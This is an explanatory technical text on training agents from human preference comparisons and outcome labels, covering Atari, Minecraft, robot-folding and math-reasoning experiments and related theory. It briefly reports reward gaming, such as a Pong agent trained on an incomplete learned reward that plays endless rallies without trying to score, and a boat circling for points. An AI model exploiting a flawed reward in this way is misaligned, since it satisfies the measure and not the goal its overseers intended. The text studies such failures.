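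If people judge by regret, much existing work has misread their answers by assuming they judge by summed reward. According to *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023), a reward model trained on this assumption learns roughly the advantage of each action over the best one, which is zero for the best action and negative for all others. An agent that maximises this advantage still picks the best actions, and *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) notes that the resulting policy is equivalent to the optimal one. This may be why the standard method works as well as it does. But the zero-point problem remains, because a constant error in such a reward could still teach the agent to prolong an attempt or cut it short.

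Regret-based answers resolve some ambiguities that answers based on summed rewards do not. A judge who goes by regret rates winning and losing the gamble equally, because the decision was the same, and ranks both above safety only if the gamble was worth taking. Knox and colleagues prove that enough answers of this kind always reveal the best policies. But the answers don't show how much better winning is than losing, so if the odds later change, the agent cannot work out whether to gamble. Skalse and colleagues prove that this limit applies more generally, to any data that depends on the reward only through values such as Q*.

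The regret account also poses a problem for the case for judging outcomes. Judging outcomes was supposed to require less expertise, but people who judge by regret must have some idea of the best possible behaviour. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption holds less well when the judge knows less. *SP3O* (2026) proposes a weaker version, in which the judge only needs to understand what tends to happen under the policy being judged.

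People may also take into account what they believe the agent can do. A short road along a cliff is the best route for a perfect driver but a poor choice for a clumsy one. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed some participants a video of a simulated self-driving car behaving well, showed others a video of it crashing, and showed a third group no video. All participants then compared fast and cautious driving. Those who had seen the crash favoured caution more than those who had seen the car behave well, but the effect was small, and the group that saw no video did not differ significantly from either of the others.

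It is less clear whether judges should make such allowances. In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, an agent that made half of its moves at random did better when the judge knew this than when the judge assumed the agent was flawless. But when only 10% of moves were random, the agent did better with the judge who assumed it was flawless, earning an average return of 3.11 against 1.47.

People can also be steered towards one way of judging. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) used a similar delivery game and taught participants to calculate either summed reward or regret. Participants' answers moved towards whichever they had learned. Changing only the question had weaker effects. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards summed reward, while asking "Which path reflects better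 decision-making?" made no significant difference, perhaps because people already leaned towards regret. There were only nine people in each group, but people asked "which is better?" evidently have to decide for themselves what "better" means.

Whether people judge by return or by regret matters most when they compare clips. If two complete attempts start from the same situation and chance plays no part, the attempt with the higher return also has the lower regret, by the same margin. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses whole trajectories for this reason, although this makes it harder to work out which steps earned the reward. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) applies regret to language models, but Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that most training of these models treats a response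 as a single decision, which largely removes the difference between return and regret.

### Judges who disagree

A reward model usually learns from several people but gives each outcome a single score. If 60 out of 100 judges firmly prefer a wide waterfall and 40 firmly prefer a tall one, the Bradley–Terry model gives the wide one a lead of 0.41. It would give the same lead if all 100 judges mildly preferred the wide one, each choosing it six times in ten. The score therefore doesn't distinguish a divided group from an undecided one, and an agent that maximises it will make wide waterfalls for everybody.

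Sometimes no set of scores fits the judgements. Suppose one judge ranks three waterfalls A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three judges prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. If A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, then A must score higher than C, but most of the judges prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three waterfalls the same score and predicts a tie for every pair, although none of the judges thinks any two are tied.

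Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, found cycles of this kind, larger than chance would produce, in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between answers from two chatbots. Xing attributes the cycles to judges' limited attention, so a weak preference may mean that two answers are nearly equal in quality or that the difference is hard to notice.

Differences in how carefully judges compare outcomes can even reverse a ranking. Suppose waterfall A is 2 points better than waterfall C, and waterfall B is 1 point better than C. Careful judges compare B with C and choose B 73% of the time. Hurried judges compare A with C, notice only a fifth of the difference, and choose A 60% of the time. A reward model trained on these answers will rank B above A, because B beat C more often. Collecting more answers from the same judges would increase the model's confidence in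 the wrong order.

People may also use grades differently, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. Comparisons avoid this problem because each judge applies the same standard to both items, but judges may still differ in taste and in what they think their answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite studies in which people who believed their answers would train a system sometimes set aside their own judgement to teach it the norms they thought it should have.

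## Training agents on learned rewards in games, simulators and real robots

An agent's behaviour changes as it trains, so a reward model that fits people's earlier answers may have to score behaviour they haven't judged. For example, a model trained only on clips of a robot lying on its back may soon have to score a robot that runs. Christiano and colleagues therefore kept collecting comparisons throughout training, and later projects in Minecraft used much of the same design.

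### Three processes at once

Christiano and colleagues trained the policy, collected comparisons and refitted the reward model in three separate processes that ran without waiting for each other. The reward kept changing while the policy was learning from it, so they chose algorithms that tolerate such changes and, on the robot tasks, adjusted a bonus for varied actions to keep the policy exploring.

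Clips from an untrained policy acting at random supplied the first comparisons, which made up a quarter of the total on the robot tasks and numbered 500 per game on Atari. On Atari, the reward model trained on these comparisons before the policy began to learn, because a nearly random reward might otherwise have pushed the policy into behaviour it could not later unlearn. After that, the rate of new comparisons fell by about half each time the agent's total experience doubled. The Atari reward model trained on only the latest 3,000 comparisons, which gave more weight to the agent's recent behaviour.

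To measure the results, Christiano and colleagues chose eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games that already had a programmatic reward, and hid that reward from the agent. They blacked out the score on the game screen, because a network could have learned to read the reward from it.

Contractors who knew nothing about the algorithm gave most of the human labels, though one of the researchers labelled two of the robot tasks. The contractors received a sentence or two about each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. The instructions told them to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and to judge only by events they saw. For a robot called Hopper, better meant moving further to the right, with height as the tie-breaker. The contractors applied a written standard close to the hidden reward, so the experiments are a good test of whether comparisons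 can convey a known goal, but a weaker test for a vague goal such as "scenic".

### What 700 and 5,500 comparisons achieved

On the robot tasks, agents trained with 700 human comparisons nearly matched agents trained on the true reward. In parallel runs, a program gave the labels and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. Depending on the task, a human label ranged from half as useful as one of the program's labels to equally useful. With 1,400 of the program's labels, agents trained on the learned reward did slightly better than those trained on the true one. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the reward model had learned to reward behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, which would give the agent useful feedback sooner.

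The Atari games were harder. With 3,300 labels from the program, agents matched or came close to ordinary reinforcement learning on BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert they reached that level more slowly, and on Space Invaders and Breakout they improved a lot but never reached it. People gave 5,500 labels per game, which often worked about as well as the program's 3,300. The difference may be due to human mistakes, disagreement between contractors, or the contractors' uneven pace of work, which could have concentrated their labels on a narrow range of situations.

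Human labels led to better results than the program's labels on two tasks. The instructions for the Ant robot were to prefer clips in which it stood upright, which proved a useful hint. The programmatic reward also included a bonus for staying upright, but it was less effective. In Enduro, a driving game, an agent that acts at random seldom overtakes, so it gets little from the score. People tended to favour any progress towards overtaking, and the agent trained on their labels beat one trained on the score with the same learning algorithm. However, a different algorithm reached comparable results from the score alone, and each result with human labels comes from a single run.

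Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game, roughly five hours' work, cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, while computing cost about $25. They concluded that reducing the number of labels much further would save little, because computing already cost almost as much.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also reports three behaviours for which the researchers had no reward function and gave the labels themselves. In the best-known case, a simulated robot called Hopper learned to do a backflip, land upright and repeat it after 900 comparisons, made in less than an hour. Another simulated robot learned to move forward on one leg after 800 comparisons. In Enduro, an agent learned to drive level with other cars after about 1,300 comparisons, although changes in the background confused it. These cases are closest to the method's purpose, but the evidence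 is video, and the people who judged the final behaviour had also trained it.

### Why the questions have to continue

Using the program's labels, Christiano and colleagues then removed parts of the system one at a time to see which mattered. In one version, they collected all the comparisons at the start of training. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots.

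A reward model that learns only from early clips captures just part of the true reward. Early Pong clips presumably contain many missed balls and few winning shots, so the model can learn to penalize misses without learning to reward winning shots. The policy then gets very good at not missing. This resembles the boat that circled for points, except that the faulty reward was learned from data instead of written by a programmer. New comparisons can correct the reward model, because a judge who sees an endless rally can prefer a clip in which the agent scores.

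Starting from random behaviour also wastes effort, because people must compare clips in which very little goes right. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues first trained the policy to imitate a human expert. They then trained a reward model on comparisons between clips, and used reinforcement learning on that reward to improve the policy beyond what it had copied. Adding demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach the same performance, because a person can convey more by playing than by answering questions. This saves time only on tasks that somebody can demonstrate. Some of the preferences came from a program that read the game's score rather than from a person.

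### Minecraft without a score

The BASALT competitions ranked agents by human comparisons, whatever training method a team had used, and had no hidden score to check agents against. In 2021, contractors watched pairs of videos of agents attempting the same task in the same world and said which agent had done better. Thousands of these answers were converted into scores using TrueSkill, a rating system that, like Elo, estimates skill from match results.

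The 2021 winner, team KAIROS, combined hand-written scripts with learned parts. People labelled about 82,000 images to train a classifier that recognised features such as caves and mountains, and a network trained on demonstrations steered the agent to a suitable spot. The second-place team used only imitation.

NotYourRL, the team in third place, followed the method of Ibarz and colleagues but ran out of time to collect human judgements, so it used a script to label the clips. The script always ranked human play above the agent's, the agent's play above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The reward model predicted these labels with over 80% accuracy on all four tasks, but it did not visibly improve the agent, and the team left it out of the final entry. Shah and colleagues suggest that the labels contained too little information about the tasks. A model could probably predict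 them by recognising how a human player moves, without learning anything about the tasks. The result shows that a reward model can be accurate without being useful, but it isn't evidence against human comparisons, because the labels came from a script.

In 2022, the organisers gave every team a better starting point by providing VPT, a model that had learned to play Minecraft from online videos and could already find its way around. *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, 2023) reports the scores, some of which appear below. The judges were 65 online workers who had passed a test of basic Minecraft knowledge and had to justify each choice in writing.

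| Player or agent | Main method | Waterfall | Average of four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human 2 | Expert play | 2.42 | 2.43 |
| Human 1 | Expert play | 1.94 | 2.17 |
| GoUp | Scripts and trained classifiers | 1.21 | 0.73 |
| UniTeam | Copying actions from similar recorded situations | −0.10 | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation (behavioural cloning) | −0.23 | −0.32 |
| KAIROS | Imitation and learned preferences | −0.32 | −0.36 |
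| KABasalt | Imitation and learned preferences | −0.23 | −0.38 |
| Random agent | Random actions | −1.29 | −1.35 |

The winning team, GoUp, noticed that all four tasks begin with searching for a target, such as a cave, an animal or flat ground. The team labelled thousands of images to train networks to recognise these targets, and scripted much of what the agent did after finding them. The agent built houses by running fixed routines for pillars, walls and doors.

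KAIROS and KABasalt both won research prizes for approaches built on learned preferences, but scored below the organisers' baseline. KAIROS had people compare videos of the agent and fitted a reward model to their answers, while the policy continued to imitate demonstrations. KABasalt similarly planned to use imitation followed by reward modelling. Its main contribution was making VPT work with existing reinforcement learning software.

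The gaps between these two entries and the baseline are only 0.04 and 0.06, much too small to rank the three. The scores also do not isolate the effect of the reward model, because both entries combined it with imitation and neither team entered a version without it. When the organisers retrained the leading entries, they allowed only four days on one graphics card and the ten hours of human feedback. According to *BEDD*, the competition's judges spent 273 hours on 3,049 comparisons, or more than five minutes on each. At that rate, ten hours would yield about 110 comparisons, while the backflip alone took 900. The judges also had to answer extra questions and explain their choices, so a team that asked only for a preference, or showed shorter clips, could have collected more.

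The results show that on long tasks with little feedback, preference learning had no visible advantage over copying, while engineering for the particular task had a large advantage. GoUp's house-building routines would not help with a different task, but a general method of learning from judgements might. The 2022 human scores also show that every method had much room to improve.

### Labelling a robot's whole attempt

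Recent work on real robots often uses one success-or-failure label per attempt instead of comparisons of short clips. The policy is usually a *vision-language-action model*, a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. It first learns by imitating people who operate the robot remotely, so some of its own first attempts succeed.

Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe a model of this kind from the robotics company Physical Intelligence, and a training method called RECAP. The robot tries to fold a shirt, for example, and human raters judge the attempt on several measures of quality. The researchers combine these ratings into a single label, success or failure. A fixed formula then assigns the rewards:

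$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the last step of a success} \\ -C & \text{at the last step of a failure} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

C is a large constant that makes failures much worse than successes. Among successes, the quickest has the highest return. Each attempt gets its own label, so RECAP has no reward model that predicts human verdicts. Labelling every attempt is practical because attempts on these tasks have time limits of 200 to 600 seconds and a round of training uses hundreds of them. It would not have been practical for Atari agents that trained for 50 million steps.

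From these rewards, the system trains a value function, a network that predicts the return from any point in an attempt. On the way to a success, this is minus the number of steps that remain. The value function shows which actions helped. For a stretch of N steps, the advantage is

$$A = r_t + \dots + r_{t+N-1} + V(o_{t+N}) - V(o_t)$$

where o is what the robot observes and V is the predicted return. Suppose that V is −100 before a stretch of ten steps and −80 after it. The robot has spent ten steps but come twenty steps closer to finishing, so the advantage is −10 − 80 + 100, or 10. If it crumples the shirt and V falls to −130, the advantage is −40. COACH asked a trainer to estimate a similar quantity for each action, but here people judge only the finished attempt and the network estimates the rest.

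The last step is to improve the policy. Many algorithms for this require the probability of each action under the policy, which is hard to obtain from π∗0.6 because of the way it generates movements. RECAP instead adds the text "Advantage: positive" to the model's input if the action's advantage exceeds a threshold for the task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. When an expert takes over to correct a mistake, RECAP always marks the corrections as positive. The model then learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, each given its text. During deployment, the model always receives the positive text, which makes the better actions more likely.

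RECAP started from a policy that had already learned each task from demonstrations. It more than doubled successes per hour at making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts raised successes per hour by 50% without any human corrections. Amin and colleagues also tried two established algorithms on the same robot data, and both did far worse than RECAP.

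The clearest evidence that the labels help comes from a test in which the robot had to fold one orange T-shirt with the collar facing up. The researchers laid out the shirt in a way that often made the original policy fail. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections or new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. The task was narrow and had a fixed start, but the result shows that judging outcomes can remove a particular fault without anyone showing the robot how to fix it.

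RECAP needs a policy that already does something sensible. It explores mostly through chance variation in the policy's actions and through human takeovers, so a robot that never came close to folding a shirt would have little to learn from. People also have to label the attempts and reset the scene between them, which Amin and colleagues list as a limitation.

### Getting more from each label

A success label does not distinguish a smooth attempt from one in which the robot fumbles for a minute before recovering. RECAP penalizes every step, which combines speed and success in a single number. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HABC, which predicts the two separately. It trains one predictor on successes and failures to estimate whether an attempt will succeed, and another on successes only to estimate how many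 steps remain if it does.

HABC then weights each action from a successful attempt before the policy imitates it:

$$g = 1 + \tanh\big[(1-p)\,A_v + p\,A_e\big]$$

Here p is the predicted probability of success before the action, A_v measures how much the action improved the chance of success, and A_e measures how quickly it brought the end closer. Fang and colleagues calculate A_v from the log odds. If a good grasp raises the probability of success from 0.3 to 0.6 and progress is at the expected speed, the weight is about 1.7. If the probability of success is 0.95 and the robot wastes a step, the weight is about 0.26. So the policy copies the grasp much more strongly than the wasted step. Actions from failed attempts get a weight of zero, but those attempts still help train the first predictor.

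If a human operator takes over to rescue an attempt and it succeeds, labelling the whole attempt a success would reinforce the mistake that made the rescue necessary. HABC therefore applies the label only to what the robot does after the last takeover, and separately trains the policy to imitate the operator's corrections.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on a two-armed robot with three tasks: putting a marker into a pencil pouch and zipping it, opening a paper bag and putting a bottle in it, and packing three items into a drawstring bag. Policies trained on 200 demonstrations per task succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. After HABC training, the best versions reached 92%, 88% and 38%. Operators took over in about half of the failed training attempts, so these gains come from human corrections as well as outcome labels. Fang and colleagues do not say whether a person or a program recorded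 the outcomes.

The best versions of HABC had also trained for more rounds than the methods Fang and colleagues compared it with. With equal training, HABC reached 60%, 78% and 22%, still the highest rate on every task. Each figure comes from 50 trials, so the rise from 12% to 22% on the drawstring bag is five extra successes and could be luck, but the improvements on the other two tasks are too large for that.

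### Learning the probability of success

*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again uses a separate reward model, called eVTA₀. This vision-language model takes the task description and five recent observations and predicts the probability that the attempt will succeed. At the end of an attempt, its training target is the outcome. At earlier steps, the target is the prediction that a slowly updated copy of the model makes one step later, so information about the outcome gradually spreads back to the start of the attempt.

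The reward at each step is the predicted probability of success minus 1, which settles the zero-point problem by making the reward at every step negative. The reward is −0.1 when success is 90% likely and −0.8 when it is 20% likely.

In the LIBERO robot simulator, where a program checks each result, Wu and colleagues trained policies on several kinds of reward for 6,400 attempts per set of tasks. Their learned reward gave the best average on all four sets, raising success by 5.4 to 13.8 percentage points. On the set with the longest tasks, it added 10.8 points, while the reward formula from π∗0.6 added 2.2 and a plain success-or-failure reward lowered performance by 1.4. The comparison with π∗0.6 tests only its reward formula, because Wu and colleagues used a different learning algorithm from RECAP.

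On a real robot arm, they trained the reward model on 50 attempts, improved the policy, collected 50 more attempts from the new policy, and updated both again. Success rose from 32 to 42 out of 50 at picking a carrot off a moving conveyor, and from 30 to 43 out of 50 at stacking one shuttlecock on another. A reward model trained once on the same number of attempts led to 36 successes with the carrot and 39 with the shuttlecocks. The differences are small, but like the Pong experiment, they suggest that a reward model works better when it is updated as the policy changes.

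Some attempts run out of time when they are almost finished, and Wu and colleagues did not want to label these as complete failures. They used another model to measure how closely each failed attempt resembled successful ones, and gave the closer ones a higher target. A model therefore supplied part of the judgement in the outcome labels. They do not say who or what decided whether an attempt on the real robot had succeeded.

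In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose replacing most of the human scoring with image comparison. The robot would score each attempt by comparing its final camera image with those of successful demonstrations, using the visual network already in its policy. They have not yet trained a policy this way. Near misses will be the difficult cases, because a cube held just above a container can look much like one resting inside it. They plan to test the score on such cases and to check it against independently verified outcomes while the robot learns.

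## How one verdict on a whole episode can teach individual actions

A robot makes thousands of small movements while it folds a shirt, and a rater who labels the result a success doesn't say which of them helped. The policy can improve only by changing single actions, so when people judge only outcomes, the learning algorithm has to work out how much each action contributed to the result. This problem is called credit assignment. Theorists have worked out how much an algorithm can learn from outcome labels and how many labels it needs. Other researchers have tested whether language models learn better when every step gets its own label.

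### Who works out which actions mattered

When an agent learns from demonstrations or ratings of single actions, a person has to do the credit assignment, working out which actions lead to good outcomes. Leike and colleagues argue that agents trained this way will seldom become much better than people. In reward modelling, the reinforcement learning algorithm does the credit assignment instead, by searching for behaviour that the person would judge favourably. Someone who has an idea of the right behaviour can still add a hint by shaping the reward.

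The simplest algorithm for the job gives every action in an attempt the same credit. It changes the policy's weights in the direction

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} \nabla \log \pi(a_h \mid s_h)\right) R(\tau)\right]$$

where J is the expected return and H is the number of steps in an attempt, or *horizon*. The sum in the large brackets is the change that would make all the actions in the attempt more likely, and the return R sets its size.

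Suppose that 20 out of 100 waterfall attempts are good. The agent jumps on the spot once in 10 of the good attempts and 40 of the bad ones, and climbs a cliff once in 16 of the good ones and 4 of the bad ones. Good attempts get a return of 1 and bad ones get 0, and the algorithm subtracts the average of 0.2, as most versions do. Each action then gains 0.8 in a good attempt and loses 0.2 in a bad one. Jumping gains 8 and loses 8 in total, so training doesn't push the agent to jump more or less often. Climbing gains 12.8 and loses 0.8, so it becomes more common.

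In a smaller sample, jumping might turn up more often in the good attempts by luck, and long attempts contain many such irrelevant actions. Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, warn that the number of attempts this method needs can grow exponentially with H when good behaviour is hard to find by chance. They suspect that an exploration bonus would solve this, but they instead estimated the reward of each step.

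### Recovering step rewards from total scores

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B at each of two steps, and its score is a reward for the first action plus a reward for the second. The agent scores 3 for AA, 1 for AB and 2 for BA. AA and BA differ only in the first step, so A is worth 1 more than B there. AA and AB differ only in the second step, where A is worth 2 more. BB must therefore score 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, although the agent has never tried it.

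These scores don't determine how much of each total comes from each step. A and B could be worth 1 and 0 in the first step and 2 and 0 in the second, or 3 and 2 in the first step and 0 and −2 in the second. Both versions give the same four totals, so the best policy is AA either way. Like the missing zero point in comparisons, this ambiguity is harmless when every attempt has the same number of steps.

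Real scores contain errors, so an algorithm looks for the step rewards that come closest to all of them. *Least squares* is the usual method:

$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r} \sum_{(\tau, R)} \left(\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, a_h) - R\right)^2$$

The outer sum runs over the recorded attempts τ and their scores R. If the agent now tries BB and scores 0.4, no set of step rewards fits all four scores. Least squares spreads the discrepancy evenly and predicts 2.9 for AA, 1.1 for AB, 2.1 for BA and 0.3 for BB, each off by 0.1.

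All of this assumes that rewards add up. Suppose A is a round window, B is a square one, and the judge likes windows to match, so BB also scores 3. Least squares then predicts 2.25 for AA and BB and 2.75 for BA. BA, with one window of each kind, gets the highest prediction even though it is worse than either matching pair.

### What an agent can learn from its own attempts

Efroni and colleagues proved that an agent can learn from total scores alone when each score is the sum of the rewards for individual actions. Their algorithms count how often each action occurred in each situation and fit the scores to these counts. Over K attempts, the agent's expected return falls short of the best policy's by a total that grows no faster than the square root of K, ignoring logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per attempt is therefore ten times smaller for 10,000 attempts than for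 100.

The agent also has to choose attempts it can learn something new from. One version favours policies whose value is still uncertain, which gives the best guarantee but is intractable to compute. A more practical version randomly draws a reward function that is plausible given the scores so far and follows the best policy for it. Its guarantee is weaker by a factor of √(SA), where S is the number of situations and A is the number of actions.

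Chatterji and colleagues proved that good-or-bad verdicts can also be enough. The cumulative shortfall, here the number of "good" verdicts the agent misses, again grows with the square root of the number of attempts. The matching windows are not a problem if "the windows match" is one of the features of an attempt. But somebody has to supply those features, and finding the best policy may be intractable. Their fast algorithm works only if the features add up over the steps and the agent can explore the environment thoroughly, and its guarantee improves more slowly with the number of attempts.

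Their guarantee also contains a factor that can grow exponentially with the size of the scores. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*, show that an algorithm can't avoid this when verdicts follow the logistic formula. They divide each attempt into m equal segments and give the agent feedback on each one. With good-or-bad verdicts, their bound on the shortfall contains the factor

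$$e^{H r_{\max} / 2m}$$

where r with the subscript "max" is the largest possible reward for a step. If H times that reward is 10, the factor is 148 for one verdict per attempt, 12 for two and 1.6 for ten. A matching lower bound has almost the same exponent.

This happens because a judge nearly always calls a very good attempt "good" and a very bad one "bad". Under the logistic formula, a judge calls an attempt with a score of 10 "bad" about once in 22,000 times, and one with a score of 9 about once in 8,100 times. An agent would need a huge number of verdicts to notice the difference. Shorter segments have scores closer to zero, where a difference of one point changes the verdict much more often. Comparing whole attempts can also make the difference easier to detect, because a judge who sees these two side by side picks the better one 73% of the time.

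By contrast, Du and colleagues found that extra segments hardly help when the feedback is a numerical total. A total preserves the difference between 9 and 10, which a good-or-bad verdict nearly always loses.

### Learning from recorded attempts

Sometimes the attempts are already on record and the agent can't make new ones. The learned policy may then choose actions that are rare in the records, and the estimated rewards for those actions will be unreliable. *Coverage* measures this risk. If policy μ produced the records and π is the policy of interest, the usual measure is

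$$C_{sa} = \max_{h,s,a} \frac{d_h^{\pi}(s,a)}{d_h^{\mu}(s,a)}$$

where d is the probability that a policy reaches situation s at step h and takes action a there. A low value means good coverage. A stricter measure compares the probabilities of whole trajectories instead of single steps.

The two measures can differ enormously. Suppose each attempt has 20 steps, and a coin toss chose between actions A and B at each step. Action A appears in half of the records at every step, so the step-level measure is 2 for a policy that always picks A. But a run of 20 As appears only once in 1,048,576 attempts, so the trajectory-level measure for the same policy is over a million.

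Each outcome label belongs to a whole trajectory, so one might expect outcome supervision to require the stricter kind of coverage. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* proves that step-level coverage is enough. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, least squares estimates the value of any policy with an error of at most about

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where n is the number of labelled attempts, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The proof leads to a simple recipe. Split the records in half, estimate the step rewards from the first half, write those estimates into the second half, and run any algorithm that expects a reward at every step.

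The paper concludes that outcome supervision is no harder than process supervision "up to polynomial factors in horizon", and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But polynomial factors can be large. Under this bound, an attempt ten times as long may need a thousand times as many records for the same accuracy, even if coverage stays the same.

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, calculated the price more exactly. They let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, so a return can be as high as H. To get within ε of the best policy's expected return, their algorithm needs a number of attempts on the order of

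$$\frac{H^4\, C_{sa}}{\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from logarithms. They also proved that no algorithm can improve on H⁴/ε² in general, even with good coverage and an environment that holds no surprises. The corresponding lower bound for process supervision is H³/ε². Doubling the length of an attempt therefore multiplies the required number of attempts by 16 with outcome labels, against 8 in the bound for step labels. For a fixed number of attempts, the extra factor of H raises the error by only √H.

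However, process supervision uses H labels per attempt, one for each step. Its lower bound in labels is also on the order of H⁴/ε², so in the worst case judging every step reduces the number of attempts needed but not the number of labels. Needing fewer attempts matters for a real robot, because somebody has to reset the scene after each one, but it matters much less in simulation.

Splitting totals into smaller parts hardly helps in Du and colleagues' analysis, while using only the total hurts learning in Ren and Xie's, probably in part because the two analyses assume different errors. Du and colleagues give each step its own independent error, so many of the errors cancel when the rewards are added. Ren and Xie allow any label between 0 and H that is right on average, so a single label can be wrong by almost the whole scale. A person's overall impression of a long attempt seems closer to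 Ren and Xie's assumption.

For comparisons of whole attempts, Ren and Xie replaced the least-squares step with the Bradley–Terry loss and obtained a bound with the same dependence on H, coverage and the number of labels. The bound also contains constants that depend on how the judge's choices vary with the difference in return. These constants are presumably large when most pairs have an obvious winner, for the same reason that an agent learns little from verdicts on extreme scores.

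### When one mistake ruins the attempt

In some tasks, such as writing a proof, an attempt is worth something only if every step is correct. Ren and Xie model such tasks by multiplying the step rewards, each 0 or 1, instead of adding them, and they prove that outcome labels can then be almost useless.

A lock with 20 on/off switches opens only when every switch is in the right position. If the recorded attempts set the switches at random, only about one in a million opens the lock, and every other attempt is labelled "failed", whether it had 19 switches right or none. If each switch were labelled right or wrong, a single attempt would reveal the whole combination.

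The number of attempts that outcome supervision needs here grows in proportion to 2 to the power H. The precise inequality in the proof is

$$\text{expected shortfall} \geq \tfrac{1}{4}\left(1 - n \cdot 2^{1-H}\right)$$

where n is the number of labelled attempts and a successful attempt is worth 1. Getting the shortfall below one eighth takes more than 2 to the power H − 2 attempts, or 262,144 for 20 steps. Step-level coverage is still 2 in this example, so good coverage doesn't rescue the method.

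The result is so pessimistic because random attempts almost never succeed. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time completes all 20 steps in 36% of attempts, and its failures are informative because they can be compared with its successes. This helps explain why robot systems trained on success labels start from a policy already trained on demonstrations. Ren and Xie express part of this condition as a coefficient that measures how different two sets of step rewards can be while producing nearly the same outcomes. When this coefficient and a related one for planning are small, the number of attempts needed grows only polynomially with H.

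### Language models with and without step labels

Most experiments on the question have used mathematics problems, where a step is a line of working and an attempt is a complete solution. In 2022, *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* compared supervising outcomes with supervising each step, known as process supervision. According to the summary in *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (Palandye, Glick and Kaul, 2026), training on outcomes needed few labels but often led to "flaky" reasoning, while process supervision greatly reduced errors in the working. A year later, *Let's Verify Step by Step* found stronger evidence for process supervision. Its reward model trained on people's labels for each step was better at picking out correct solutions from a set of finished ones than a model trained on outcomes. The experiment did not test how well a policy learned from either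 reward model.

Developers have since trained many reasoning models on final answers alone, and *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step* cites DeepSeek's R1 as evidence that step labels may matter less than people thought. A common algorithm is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and a program checks the answers. Each solution's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If two out of eight solutions are correct, each of those two gets an advantage of 1.73 and the others get −0.58. Every word in a solution gets the same advantage, including the words in unnecessary steps.

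When all the solutions in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail on every attempt in 66% of groups of eight. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) found in *VeriGate* that a model with 1.5 billion parameters earned no reward on 82.9% of the problems in one hard set before training, and still earned none on 78.2% after a full pass through the data.

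Agrawal and colleagues tried to fill this gap with a *process reward model*, a learned model that scores each step. They trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model in several ways and measured the percentage of problems it solved on several tests. The results for four of them appear below.

| Reward in training | AMC | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Minerva |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 15.1 | 71.1 | 39.8 | 7.4 |
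| Step scores only, multiplied into one reward | 3.6 | 31.2 | 14.2 | 6.3 |
| Step scores only, kept separate | 7.2 | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.4 |
| Final answers, with step scores only if all solutions fail | 27.7 | 72.1 | 41.6 | 9.9 |

Replacing the answer checks with step scores made this model perform much worse, but made little difference to one with 7 billion parameters. The last row shows VeriGate, Agrawal and colleagues' own method. It credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps, so a step that scores well but is followed by poor ones gains little. They report average relative improvements of about 20% for the smaller model and 12% for the larger one, but one or two tests account for most of these gains. For example, the larger model's rise from 6.7% to 10% on a 30-question competition is a relative gain of about 50%, but only one more correct answer. On GSM8K and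 MATH-500, the differences are small for both models.

The experiment by Palandye and colleagues points the other way. They trained a model with half a billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems. A program rewarded the final answer, the share of steps whose calculations matched a reference solution, or a mixture of the two. The model trained on steps alone solved 63.7% of the test problems, and the one trained on answers alone solved 53.8%. Mixtures with at least half of the weight on steps scored in between, but one with only 10% on steps did worst, at 49.3%.

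The quality of the step labels probably explains much of the disagreement. Palandye and colleagues got accurate labels from reference solutions, at least for steps that followed the expected route. Those solutions also gave the model a lot of information about how to solve each problem, which makes this form of process supervision almost a demonstration. The step scores in the VeriGate experiments came from a learned model that gave low scores to many correct solutions on hard problems.

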